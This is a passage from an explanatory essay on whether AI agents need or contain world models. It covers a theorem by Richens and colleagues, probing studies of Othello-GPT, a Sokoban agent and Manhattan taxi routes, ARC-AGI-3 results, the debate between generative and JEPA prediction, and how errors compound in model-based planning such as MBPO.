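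They also argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since learning a world model is unavoidable, and that it favours designs with an explicit one, such as Dreamer, MuZero and LeCun's. The theorem does remove one motivation. Anyone who hoped, like Brooks, to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world can't do so with an agent this general, and if the dynamics of a domain are too hard to learn, no agent will be general there. But developers have other reasons for training a policy directly, such as its speed and its independence from a separate model's errors. It might also be easier for a network to learn how the world works as a by-product of learning to act. The theorem doesn't address these reasons, because it concerns what an agent ends up knowing, not the most efficient way to train it.

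Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in a vast table, listing the right action for every goal and every history, would never predict anything. Yet the engineer's questions would recover the transition function from it as accurately as from an agent that planned, because the engineer's calculation turns the choices into probabilities. No real agent could store such a table, so a network that behaved as well would probably have to contain something more compact, perhaps something that works like a simulator. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the limited size of networks, which plays no part in the proof. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version *General agents need world models*, but "contain", the word in the longer version's title, is closer to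 what they proved.

The theorem also can't establish that any existing agent has a world model unless someone first shows that the agent is competent enough. An agent can have a more accurate model than its choices reveal. If it plans badly, it will fail many of the goals and the engineer may recover very little of the model, but researchers might still find it by examining the network's internal activity.

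## Do language models and game-playing networks already contain world models?

Richens and colleagues' theorem can't settle whether existing networks contain world models, so researchers have looked for them more directly. Some examine a network's internal activity, and others test how it behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers use different criteria for what counts as having a world model.

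### What predicting text could teach

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Much of its training text describes actions and their results, as in recipes, accident reports, laboratory notes and program logs. Knowing what happens to dropped glass makes it easier to predict how the sentence "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" continues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel whose last page names the culprit. A network would have to follow the plot to predict the name.

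A network can predict some text by memorising phrases, but there are far more possible situations than it could memorise. Learning how things behave lets it predict text about situations that weren't in its training data, so training favours such learning even though the objective doesn't explicitly require it. Zhu notes that further training on records of interaction can strengthen the resulting implicit world model, but warns that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions over many steps.

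### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. In his view, the model imitates people, who have world models, but doesn't have one itself. He also argued that it doesn't learn from events that contradict its predictions, because they leave its weights unchanged.

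The objection is most convincing where writers are mistaken or silent. If most of them believed that heavy objects fall faster, a perfect predictor of their text would repeat the mistake. However, some text records the world's behaviour directly, such as the output of a program, which depends on what the computer did rather than on what anyone believes. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where the reward can depend on whether a program works. So the objection applies less to current systems than to a pure predictor of human writing.

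LeCun's objection about data compares language models with children. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's argument at a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun has given figures in other talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

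16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^{14} bytes.

This is about as much data as the training text of a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because successive video frames are nearly identical, while one sentence can summarise years of experiments. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as the child has been awake, yet people still had to divide simple tasks into stages for it. Children also act on the world and see the results, so their advantage may not come from watching alone. Many current language models also train on images.

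LeCun also objects that language models don't plan. They produce each token with a fixed amount of computation and don't have to compare the consequences of different answers before starting one. But they could still plan. A network might learn to search within its own computations, or write out several options before choosing one, as some language agents do when they simulate actions before taking them.

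### Do errors build up?

LeCun's third argument is mathematical. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and the answer can never return. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.01, the chance is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. With a smaller e, the chance falls more slowly but still falls as the number of tokens grows.

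The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, a model makes more errors on hard questions. Suppose e is 0 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the rest. If the answers are equally long, the average error rate per token is still 0.01, but at least half of the answers will be correct, however long they are.

The assumption that errors are beyond repair matters even more. A model can notice a mistake in a calculation and write a correction. Suppose that at each step an answer on the right track leaves it with probability e, and one on the wrong track returns with probability r. The chance p of being on the right track then follows

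p_{t+1} = (1 − e)p_t + r(1 − p_t),

and settles at r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, it settles at about 95 per cent and stays there however long the answer is. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

How close r is to zero depends on the task and the training. The survey *World Models* reports that language models used as simulators become substantially less accurate as rollouts get longer. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that errors build up quickly when a network predicts continuous positions from its own earlier predictions. Adding noise to the positions in its training data made it much more robust. They also suggest that tokens correct some of the error, because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. The formula therefore describes a real danger, but it doesn't prove that language models must fail at long tasks.

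### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a world model in a network small enough to study closely. They trained the network, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap. They gave it only the sequence of squares played, and never the rules or a view of the board.

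After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then retrained it on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it hadn't simply memorised the games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on Othello-GPT and about 25 per cent of the time on the untrained copy. The comparison is necessary because a probe could compute much of the board itself from traces of the moves in the network's activity.

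A probe can also fail because the researchers have described the state in the wrong terms. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which took only weighted sums of the activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Weighted sums are enough to recover the board when the discs are described this way.

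A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per board, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. It averaged 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

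By this test, a network has a model if its activity encodes the state and its predictions depend on that encoding. A world model must also represent how the state changes, so encoding the positions of discs would not be enough. Othello-GPT sees only moves, so it can keep its encoding of the board up to date only if it has learned which discs each move flips.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Because they had trained the models on Othello, the result shows that such networks can learn a small world from sequences of moves, but not that a chatbot has an equally accurate model of an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

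### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without an explicit world model. The agent's memory is a grid matching the board, and it updates this memory three times before each move.

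Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

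The researchers tested whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour by building puzzles with a short route and a long one, then editing the agent's memory to favour the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent after random edits of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of trials, compared with 4.1 per cent after random edits.

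This is good evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans, although the evidence that it evaluates its plans is mainly examples. The probes also recovered less than a transition function. They showed what the agent expected to do and where the boxes would go as a result, but not what would follow from other actions it might take. The grid-shaped memory also suits this game unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

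### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of places, the first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

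Choosing legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map, because many intersections allow the same turns. The researchers' compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that has learned the map should accept the same ones after either route. In the detour test, the program sometimes replaces the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network has to continue from there. All figures in the table are percentages.

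| Training routes | Intersection found by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92 | 5 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Without detours, all three networks almost always chose legal turns, but two of them failed after very few detours. Those two had seen only efficient routes, so they had little practice at recovering from wrong turns. The third network was trained on random walks, which gave it much more varied experience. Even so, the map that researchers drew from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions.

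On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the version trained on championship games failed and broke down as soon as the researchers forced an unexpected move. Language models also did badly. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it received, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues. These results are from 2024, and the language models tested are now several generations old.

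Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the network trained on random walks was far from having learned the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's internal activity and disagreed. They could use it to identify the current intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also recover the next intersection for 89 per cent of combinations of an intersection and a legal move. When they edited the activity to place the taxi one move from its destination, the network chose the right final move in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent when the edit placed the taxi at a random intersection.

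They traced the failures to errors in how the network tracks its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the correct intersection weakens and a wrong one can replace it. Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The network also uses its estimates of recent positions, which often restore the correct one, a kind of repair that LeCun's formula leaves out.

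Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct pattern after every move. This raised the share of legal rides from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the compression score from 52 to 69 per cent, and success in their hardest detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation, but the remaining failures show that the explanation is incomplete or the change was too weak. Their results also support part of the original conclusion. They could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, so that network does seem to lack a good map.

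The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a model. Beckmann and colleagues look for an accurate map that influences the network's choices, while the 2024 tests require the network's behaviour to be consistent with such a map. A passenger would care more about the behaviour, but an engineer trying to fix the network needs to know about the map, because a bad map and errors in tracking position need different fixes.

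### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths from the geometry of ellipses, and Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect.

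They tested how the network generalises from a small amount of new data. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should treat two situations alike when the masses, relative positions and relative velocities are alike. They trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of examples, in which the answer depended only on those quantities, and compared the copies' predictions for other situations. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

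A more direct test was to train the network to predict the gravitational force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

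By this standard, a network has a model of mechanics only if it can apply what it knows to a new question. This is stricter than requiring it to predict what happens next, which the network could already do for undisturbed orbits. But an agent would need more than those predictions. Someone who knows only that planets follow ellipses can't calculate a rocket's path after its engine fires, because that path depends on forces.

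The failure isn't inherent in this kind of network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that the network had only roughly learned which tokens were neighbours. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Networks that could see a long stretch of the orbit then fitted an ellipse to it, while those restricted to the most recent positions learned to represent Newton's force. The restriction is simple, but the people who chose it already knew Newton's equations, which need only the current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate those.

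Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on orbits. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The instructions described the numbers only as "outcomes", so the models had to infer that the numbers were forces before they could use any physics from their training. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are more than a year old.

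### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A network can contain detailed knowledge of environments like those in its training data and still be slow to learn a new one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of games, all solvable by people, that are designed to test learning in new environments. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with up to seven kinds of action. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine earlier rules with new ones. The designers avoided words, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games, so knowledge of those should help very little.

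The score also depends on how few actions the player takes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. Level 2 of a game counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. For each level it completes, the agent earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. The total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent completes four of a game's six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline. It has completed 10/21 of the game by weight, or 48 per cent, but scores only a quarter of that, 12 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that the agent solved levels slowly, rather than that it learned nothing.

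In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) cites ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played. In some, the models noticed what an action did in one place but failed to infer the general rule. In others, they assumed the game worked like a familiar one, or completed an early level without learning anything they could use in the next.

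By November the scores were much higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score and keeps 55 unpublished games for its own evaluations, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain such results. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that the benchmark measures a model together with the software around it.

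Rodionov's experiments show how such an agent may work. While playing, some versions of the agent had to write a program that simulated the game, which was in effect an explicit world model. The most demanding version also had to check that its program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. Another version only had to keep notes in words, although it could still run short programs. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the 25 public games, both when it had to write a simulator and when it only had to keep notes. In the notes version, it used 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov warns that the games were public before the model's release, so it may have encountered them in training.

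These results are the best available answer to the claim that language models can only repeat what people have said about the world. Nobody had written about the rules of the unpublished games, so the agents had to discover them by acting and observing. They must also have revised their expectations when an action had an unexpected result, or they couldn't have matched human efficiency. Sutton's point about learning still partly holds, because an agent keeps what it learns in a game in its notes and recent context rather than in its weights. In Rodionov's experiments, nothing carried over from one game to the next.

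We can infer much less from these results about physical environments. An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't advance until the player acts, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. Its designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. Some games involve gravity or bouncing, but only as simple rules on a grid. A robot opening an unfamiliar machine has to deal with friction, hidden parts and continuous movement, and a wrong move may break something. Vision-language-action models can already fold laundry, but they needed large collections of robot recordings as well as text and images. Their success therefore doesn't show that they learned how cloth moves from text, or that they could learn how a new machine behaves as quickly as Astra learns the rules of a new game.

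## Should a world model predict images or abstract representations?

Developers of explicit world models have to decide what the models should predict. A generative world model, such as Google's Genie or Nvidia's Cosmos, learns to produce the next image, while a JEPA learns to predict only a representation of it. In a September 2026 keynote, translated in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun advised computer-vision researchers to give up generative models altogether. He argues that a model trained on pixels wastes capacity on details that it can't predict or that don't matter. When a camera films the corner of a room, for example, the current frame doesn't show whether someone is about to walk in or the light is about to change. Much of the other detail, such as the exact texture of the carpet, makes no difference to what a robot should do.

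Defenders of generative models reply that images provide a dense training signal, which even Yu and colleagues, who work on JEPA models themselves, acknowledge. They add that having to rebuild the image prevents representation collapse, and that a model of the whole scene may already include what a later task needs. People can also look at a predicted image and notice that a cup has vanished, but they can't interpret a latent prediction made up of 192 numbers. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) states that latent predictions take less computation to generate and search but are harder to audit, since they may omit the geometry or physics that a person would check.

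### Why squared error produces a blur

Suppose a white ball hits a post and bounces left or right with equal chance, and the image has just two pixels, one on each side of the post. The next frame is then either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network that always predicts the left bounce has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. A network that predicts (0.5, 0.5) is off by 0.5 at both pixels every time, so its squared error is always 0.5. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is therefore two grey pixels, a frame that never occurs.

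The same is true of any image. If y is the real next frame, ȳ is the average of all possible next frames and ŷ is the prediction, then

E‖y − ŷ‖² = E‖y − ȳ‖² + ‖ȳ − ŷ‖².

The network can't change the first term, so it minimizes the error by predicting the average.

But y can also be an abstract representation. A JEPA trained on squared error will predict the average of two representations, unless the encoder leaves out the direction of the bounce or a latent variable supplies it. LeWorldModel has no such variable, so it faces the same problem. Predicting representations removes uncertainty about irrelevant details, such as those of the carpet, but an agent trying to catch the ball still needs some way to represent uncertainty about where it will bounce.

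### How generators avoid the blur

Current video generators pick one possible future at random instead of predicting the average of the possible futures. Many are diffusion models, which are trained to estimate a real frame from a copy with random noise added, given the earlier frames and perhaps an action. To generate a frame, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps.

Training still minimizes squared error, so the first estimate is close to the grey average. But the noise makes one side slightly brighter than the other. If the left pixel is brighter by d and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the left pixel's true brightness is

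1 / (1 + e^{−d/σ²}).

With d = 0.3, this is 0.52 when σ is 2 and 0.97 when σ is 0.3. A small difference hardly affects the estimate at first, but it decides the outcome once most of the noise is gone. The finished image contains one ball, and a different pattern of starting noise may put it on the other side.

Token models compress each frame into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary and draw the codes one at a time:

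P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Once one code has placed the ball on the left, a second ball on the right becomes very unlikely. Drawing values one by one also answers LeCun's point that no network can list a probability for every possible image. For a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a model that drew the pixel values this way would need 12,288 lists of 256 probabilities, or about three million numbers.

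Sampling avoids the blur but still takes a lot of computation. The generator still has to draw the carpet, and each sample shows only one future, so an agent that needs to know how likely a fall is must generate many. In Assran and colleagues' robot tests, Cosmos took 15 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC to choose each action. Dreamer 4 reduces the computation by generating compressed frames, but these must still contain enough information to redraw the scene.

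### Video generators that respond to actions

To be a world model for an agent, a video generator has to accept an action before each new frame, or at least every few frames. The action may be a key press, a camera movement, a robot command or a written instruction. The first Genie learned from internet videos of games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It inferred a small set of codes, each representing a common kind of change from one frame to the next, and a player then controlled the game by choosing among them. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a review of 200 papers on world models as simulators, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that these codes didn't transfer between environments, so a code for jumping learned in a platform game was no use in a racing game.

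Later versions of Genie take movement commands from a person or an AI agent. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Genie 2 could in theory run for 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier, while Genie 3 runs in real time for several minutes before visible errors appear. The Decoder's *google deepminds genie 3 generates interactive 3d worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 generates one frame at a time, based on up to a minute of what came before. Users can also change the world by typing an event. However, heise online's *Genie 3* reports that AI agents could take only a limited range of actions in these worlds, and that Genie 3 couldn't reproduce real places accurately.

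Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. It adds sound and talking characters, but so far only selected testers can use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google's Gemini models run in the background to keep the simulation consistent, although *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) notes that longer sessions still produce noticeable errors.

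Nvidia designed Cosmos for other developers to build on. It includes pretrained video models, networks for compressing video and tools for further training, so a developer can adapt it to the actions of a particular machine. OmniDreams, for example, is a Cosmos model trained further on 21,000 hours of driving. It generates camera images in real time in response to a driving program's decisions.

Several generators have already replaced a game engine for limited purposes. GameNGen is a diffusion model trained on 900 million frames of Doom, recorded along with the actions of the reinforcement learning agent that was playing. It learned to predict the next frame, and people can play the result at about 20 frames a second. In one test, people could tell its images from real ones only 58 to 60 per cent of the time. DIAMOND, another diffusion model, has a separate network that predicts rewards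 and the end of the game, so an agent can train inside it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, agents trained this way averaged 1.46 across a set of Atari games after about two hours of real play in each.

These are narrow worlds with plenty of training data. A generator tends to drift over longer periods because it bases each frame on its own earlier frames, so small mistakes become part of its input. One remedy is to include the model's own flawed frames in its training, so it learns to recover from them. Forgetting is a separate problem. A player may open a door, walk away and come back to find it closed, because the frames in which it opened are no longer in the model's memory. Some systems therefore store what they generate in a three-dimensional map. Wang and colleagues found claims of stability ranging from 40 seconds to several minutes, but no common definition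 of "stable", so the figures aren't comparable.

### Do the predictions change correctly with the action?

A driving agent deciding how hard to brake needs a model that predicts different stopping distances for gentle and hard braking. Realistic videos of the two options don't help it if the car stops in the same place in both. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested nine video generators for this ability. They took real frames from recordings of cars and robot arms and wrote 319 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differed in one physical detail and didn't state the result. Each generator received the same frame with both prompts.

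An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked whether each video followed the prompt, obeyed basic physics and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos on the same points and checked whether they ended differently in the way physics predicts. The table shows the average percentage of checks passed by five of the nine models.

| Model | Videos judged separately | Videos judged as a pair |
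|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 50.8 | 32.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 |

Seedance 2.0 made the best individual videos but fell well behind the other two leaders when the judge compared pairs. HunyuanVideo passed 64.4 per cent of the physics checks on single videos and 12.2 per cent of those on pairs. Even when both videos in a pair passed every separate check, the final difference between them was wrong in 8.3 per cent of cases. This weakens the argument that people can inspect generated images, since someone who watched only one video would have no reason to suspect an error.

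The models did best when the change had an obvious visual effect. Across all nine models, the outcomes differed as they should in 40.4 per cent of pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, 14.2 per cent of those that varied the friction of a surface and 7.4 per cent of those that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond more to visual cues than to hidden physical properties. A light object and a heavy one can look identical in the first frame, so the model has to work out the consequences from the prompt.

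The test may exaggerate the problem for agents, because every action was a written description. A model trained on a robot's numerical commands might respond to them more precisely. Cai and colleagues also didn't adapt any of the models to the task. The judge agreed with human labels only 82 per cent of the time, though people agreed with each other only 84 per cent of the time. The low scores also don't show that a JEPA would do better, because a JEPA doesn't produce videos and so can't take the test.

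Wang and colleagues describe a more general weakness. A program can read an object's position, speed or mass from an ordinary simulator at any moment, but only 6 of the 163 systems in their review could provide such information about objects other than the agent itself. A program that receives generated video usually has to estimate these values from the images, and one that receives a JEPA's representation must do so without images. *World-in-World*, a benchmark described in the same review, found that good-looking video did not guarantee success at a task and that accurate response to actions mattered more.

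### Comparing the two approaches directly

The best-known evidence for predicting representations is *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included LeCun. The team borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. They showed networks pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and never reappeared. They measured a network's "surprise" as the error in its prediction of the next frames and scored it correct if the impossible video produced the larger error, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

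V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simulated videos, 66 per cent on a second simulated set and 62 per cent on videos of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well at detecting when objects had vanished or changed shape, but it showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other, both of which matter a great deal for a robot that has to handle things.

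Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks also differed in which parts of a video they had to predict and in their training data, which can matter a great deal. V-JEPA did little better than chance when trained only on short clips of people moving objects, but it scored above 70 per cent on each property after training on just 128 hours of instructional videos. The measure of surprise may also favour V-JEPA. Most of the error in a pixel prediction may come from textures and lighting, which could hide the effect of a missing ball even if the network has represented the ball internally. VideoMAEv2 also fills in hidden patches with a single best guess, so its score is weak evidence about generators that sample, such as Genie or Cosmos.

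The result still shows that predicting representations is enough to learn some intuitive physics. Pascale Fung, a co-founder of LeCun's company AMI Labs, presented results from IntPhys 2, a harder successor test, in a July 2026 talk translated in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. People scored almost perfectly, while generative models scored 55.6 per cent at best. JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but worse than people.

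*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) compared three models for planning in navigation: its own latent model; DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen image encoder; and NWM, which generates images. NWM predicted pixels well, but planning with its images led to the largest errors and the fewest correct actions. The paper's own model did best, but unlike DINO-WM, it was also trained on what would have happened after other actions. DINO-WM beat NWM without that extra training, which makes its result more informative. However, DINO-WM started with a pretrained encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target.

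Training the same agent with and without image reconstruction gives a more controlled comparison, but the results conflict. DreamerV3 performed much worse without reconstruction, while LeWorldModel performed worse with it. This may be because DreamerV3 without reconstruction had little besides rewards to stop its encoder from discarding information, whereas LeWorldModel already had SIGReg, so reconstruction was an additional demand. The DreamerV3 result therefore shows that an encoder needs a training signal that makes it retain information, but not that the signal must come from reconstructing images. However, the first Dreamer paper tried a contrastive loss instead and found that reconstruction worked better on most tasks.

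*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that agents can earn high rewards with latent models that predict poorly. Models that received camera images lost accuracy faster over a rollout than models that received the simulator's exact state, and eventually did little better than predicting that nothing would change. Much of the problem was in estimating speed, which a single image doesn't show. The typical error in speeds recovered from the image-based models was 2 to 15 times as large as in speeds recovered from the state-based models. An encoder that discards detail may also discard information about speed, and researchers won't notice the loss from the reward alone.

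### Hybrids

A developer can train a representation to be easy to predict and still require that it can be decoded into an image. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared several ways of doing this, using representations that could be decoded into images equally well. Video models generated frames closer to the real ones, on a measure designed to match human perception, when their representations had been trained by latent prediction rather than pixel prediction. The advantage was largest when the generator had only two denoising steps. This comparison is much fairer than most, and it suggests that LeCun is right about the value of predictable representations, even for generating video. But it measured the quality of the video, not how well an agent could plan with it.

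Other hybrids also train the generator on geometry. GEM-4D trains a video model to predict the movement and appearance of each point in the scene, then converts the predicted video into robot movements. Wang and colleagues report that this raised success on real handling tasks from 61 to 81 per cent. The network learns which aspects of the image matter from this extra signal, which pixel error alone doesn't provide.

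A third group divides the work between a physical model and a generator. In OrbiSim, one module calculates the positions and speeds of objects, and a diffusion model only draws the result. RealWonder uses a conventional physics simulator to work out roughly what an action will do, then a diffusion model turns the simulator's rough images into realistic video in four steps. A planner could use the physical quantities directly and generate images only when a person wants to check them. However, someone must already have written down the relevant physics, which removes part of the reason for learning a world model from data.

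## Does planning with an explicit model beat acting directly?

An agent that plans several steps ahead bases each prediction on the one before, whether it predicts images or representations, so any error in one becomes part of the input to the next. A policy that acts directly avoids this problem because it chooses each action, or short run of actions, from a new observation. Planning can still be worthwhile if it lets the agent learn from less experience or pursue goals it never practised.

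### How errors compound

Suppose a model overestimates some quantity by 2 per cent at every step, and each prediction multiplies the error in the one before. After n steps the total error is

1.02^n − 1,

which is about 22 per cent after 10 steps and 170 per cent after 50. If the errors only added up, they would come to 20 and 100 per cent.

Some environments reduce errors instead. A ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model is slightly wrong about where it started. If each step halves the existing error and adds 2 percentage points, the total never exceeds 4 per cent. But when a pole balanced on its end starts to fall, a small error in its predicted angle grows. Contact between objects can increase errors even more, since a few millimetres may determine whether a gripper touches a cup. The accuracy of a single prediction is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can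 plan.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, calculated how much these errors could cost an agent that trains in full-length imagined rollouts. Its real return may fall short of the predicted one by as much as

2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ).

Here r is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount, ε_m is the model's error over one step, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and an unchanged policy, the limit is 198r. Even a perfect agent could earn only 100r, so the guarantee is worthless. The limit is so large because of the square in the first term, which means that doubling how far ahead the agent looks roughly quadruples the limit.

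### Short rollouts from real situations

Janner and colleagues' remedy, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts many short rollouts from situations the agent has really been in:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. Several networks learn to predict the next state and reward, each from a different random sample of the records.
3. From stored states, the current policy plays forward k steps in the model.
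4. A standard model-free algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy on these imagined steps.

With k = 10, the error in the example above can't exceed 22 per cent, even if the task lasts 1,000 steps.

For each prediction, MBPO picks one network at random from the group, which is called an ensemble. The networks tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different mistakes where data are scarce. A strategy that relies on one network's mistake is therefore likely to fail when another network makes the next prediction, which makes model exploitation harder.

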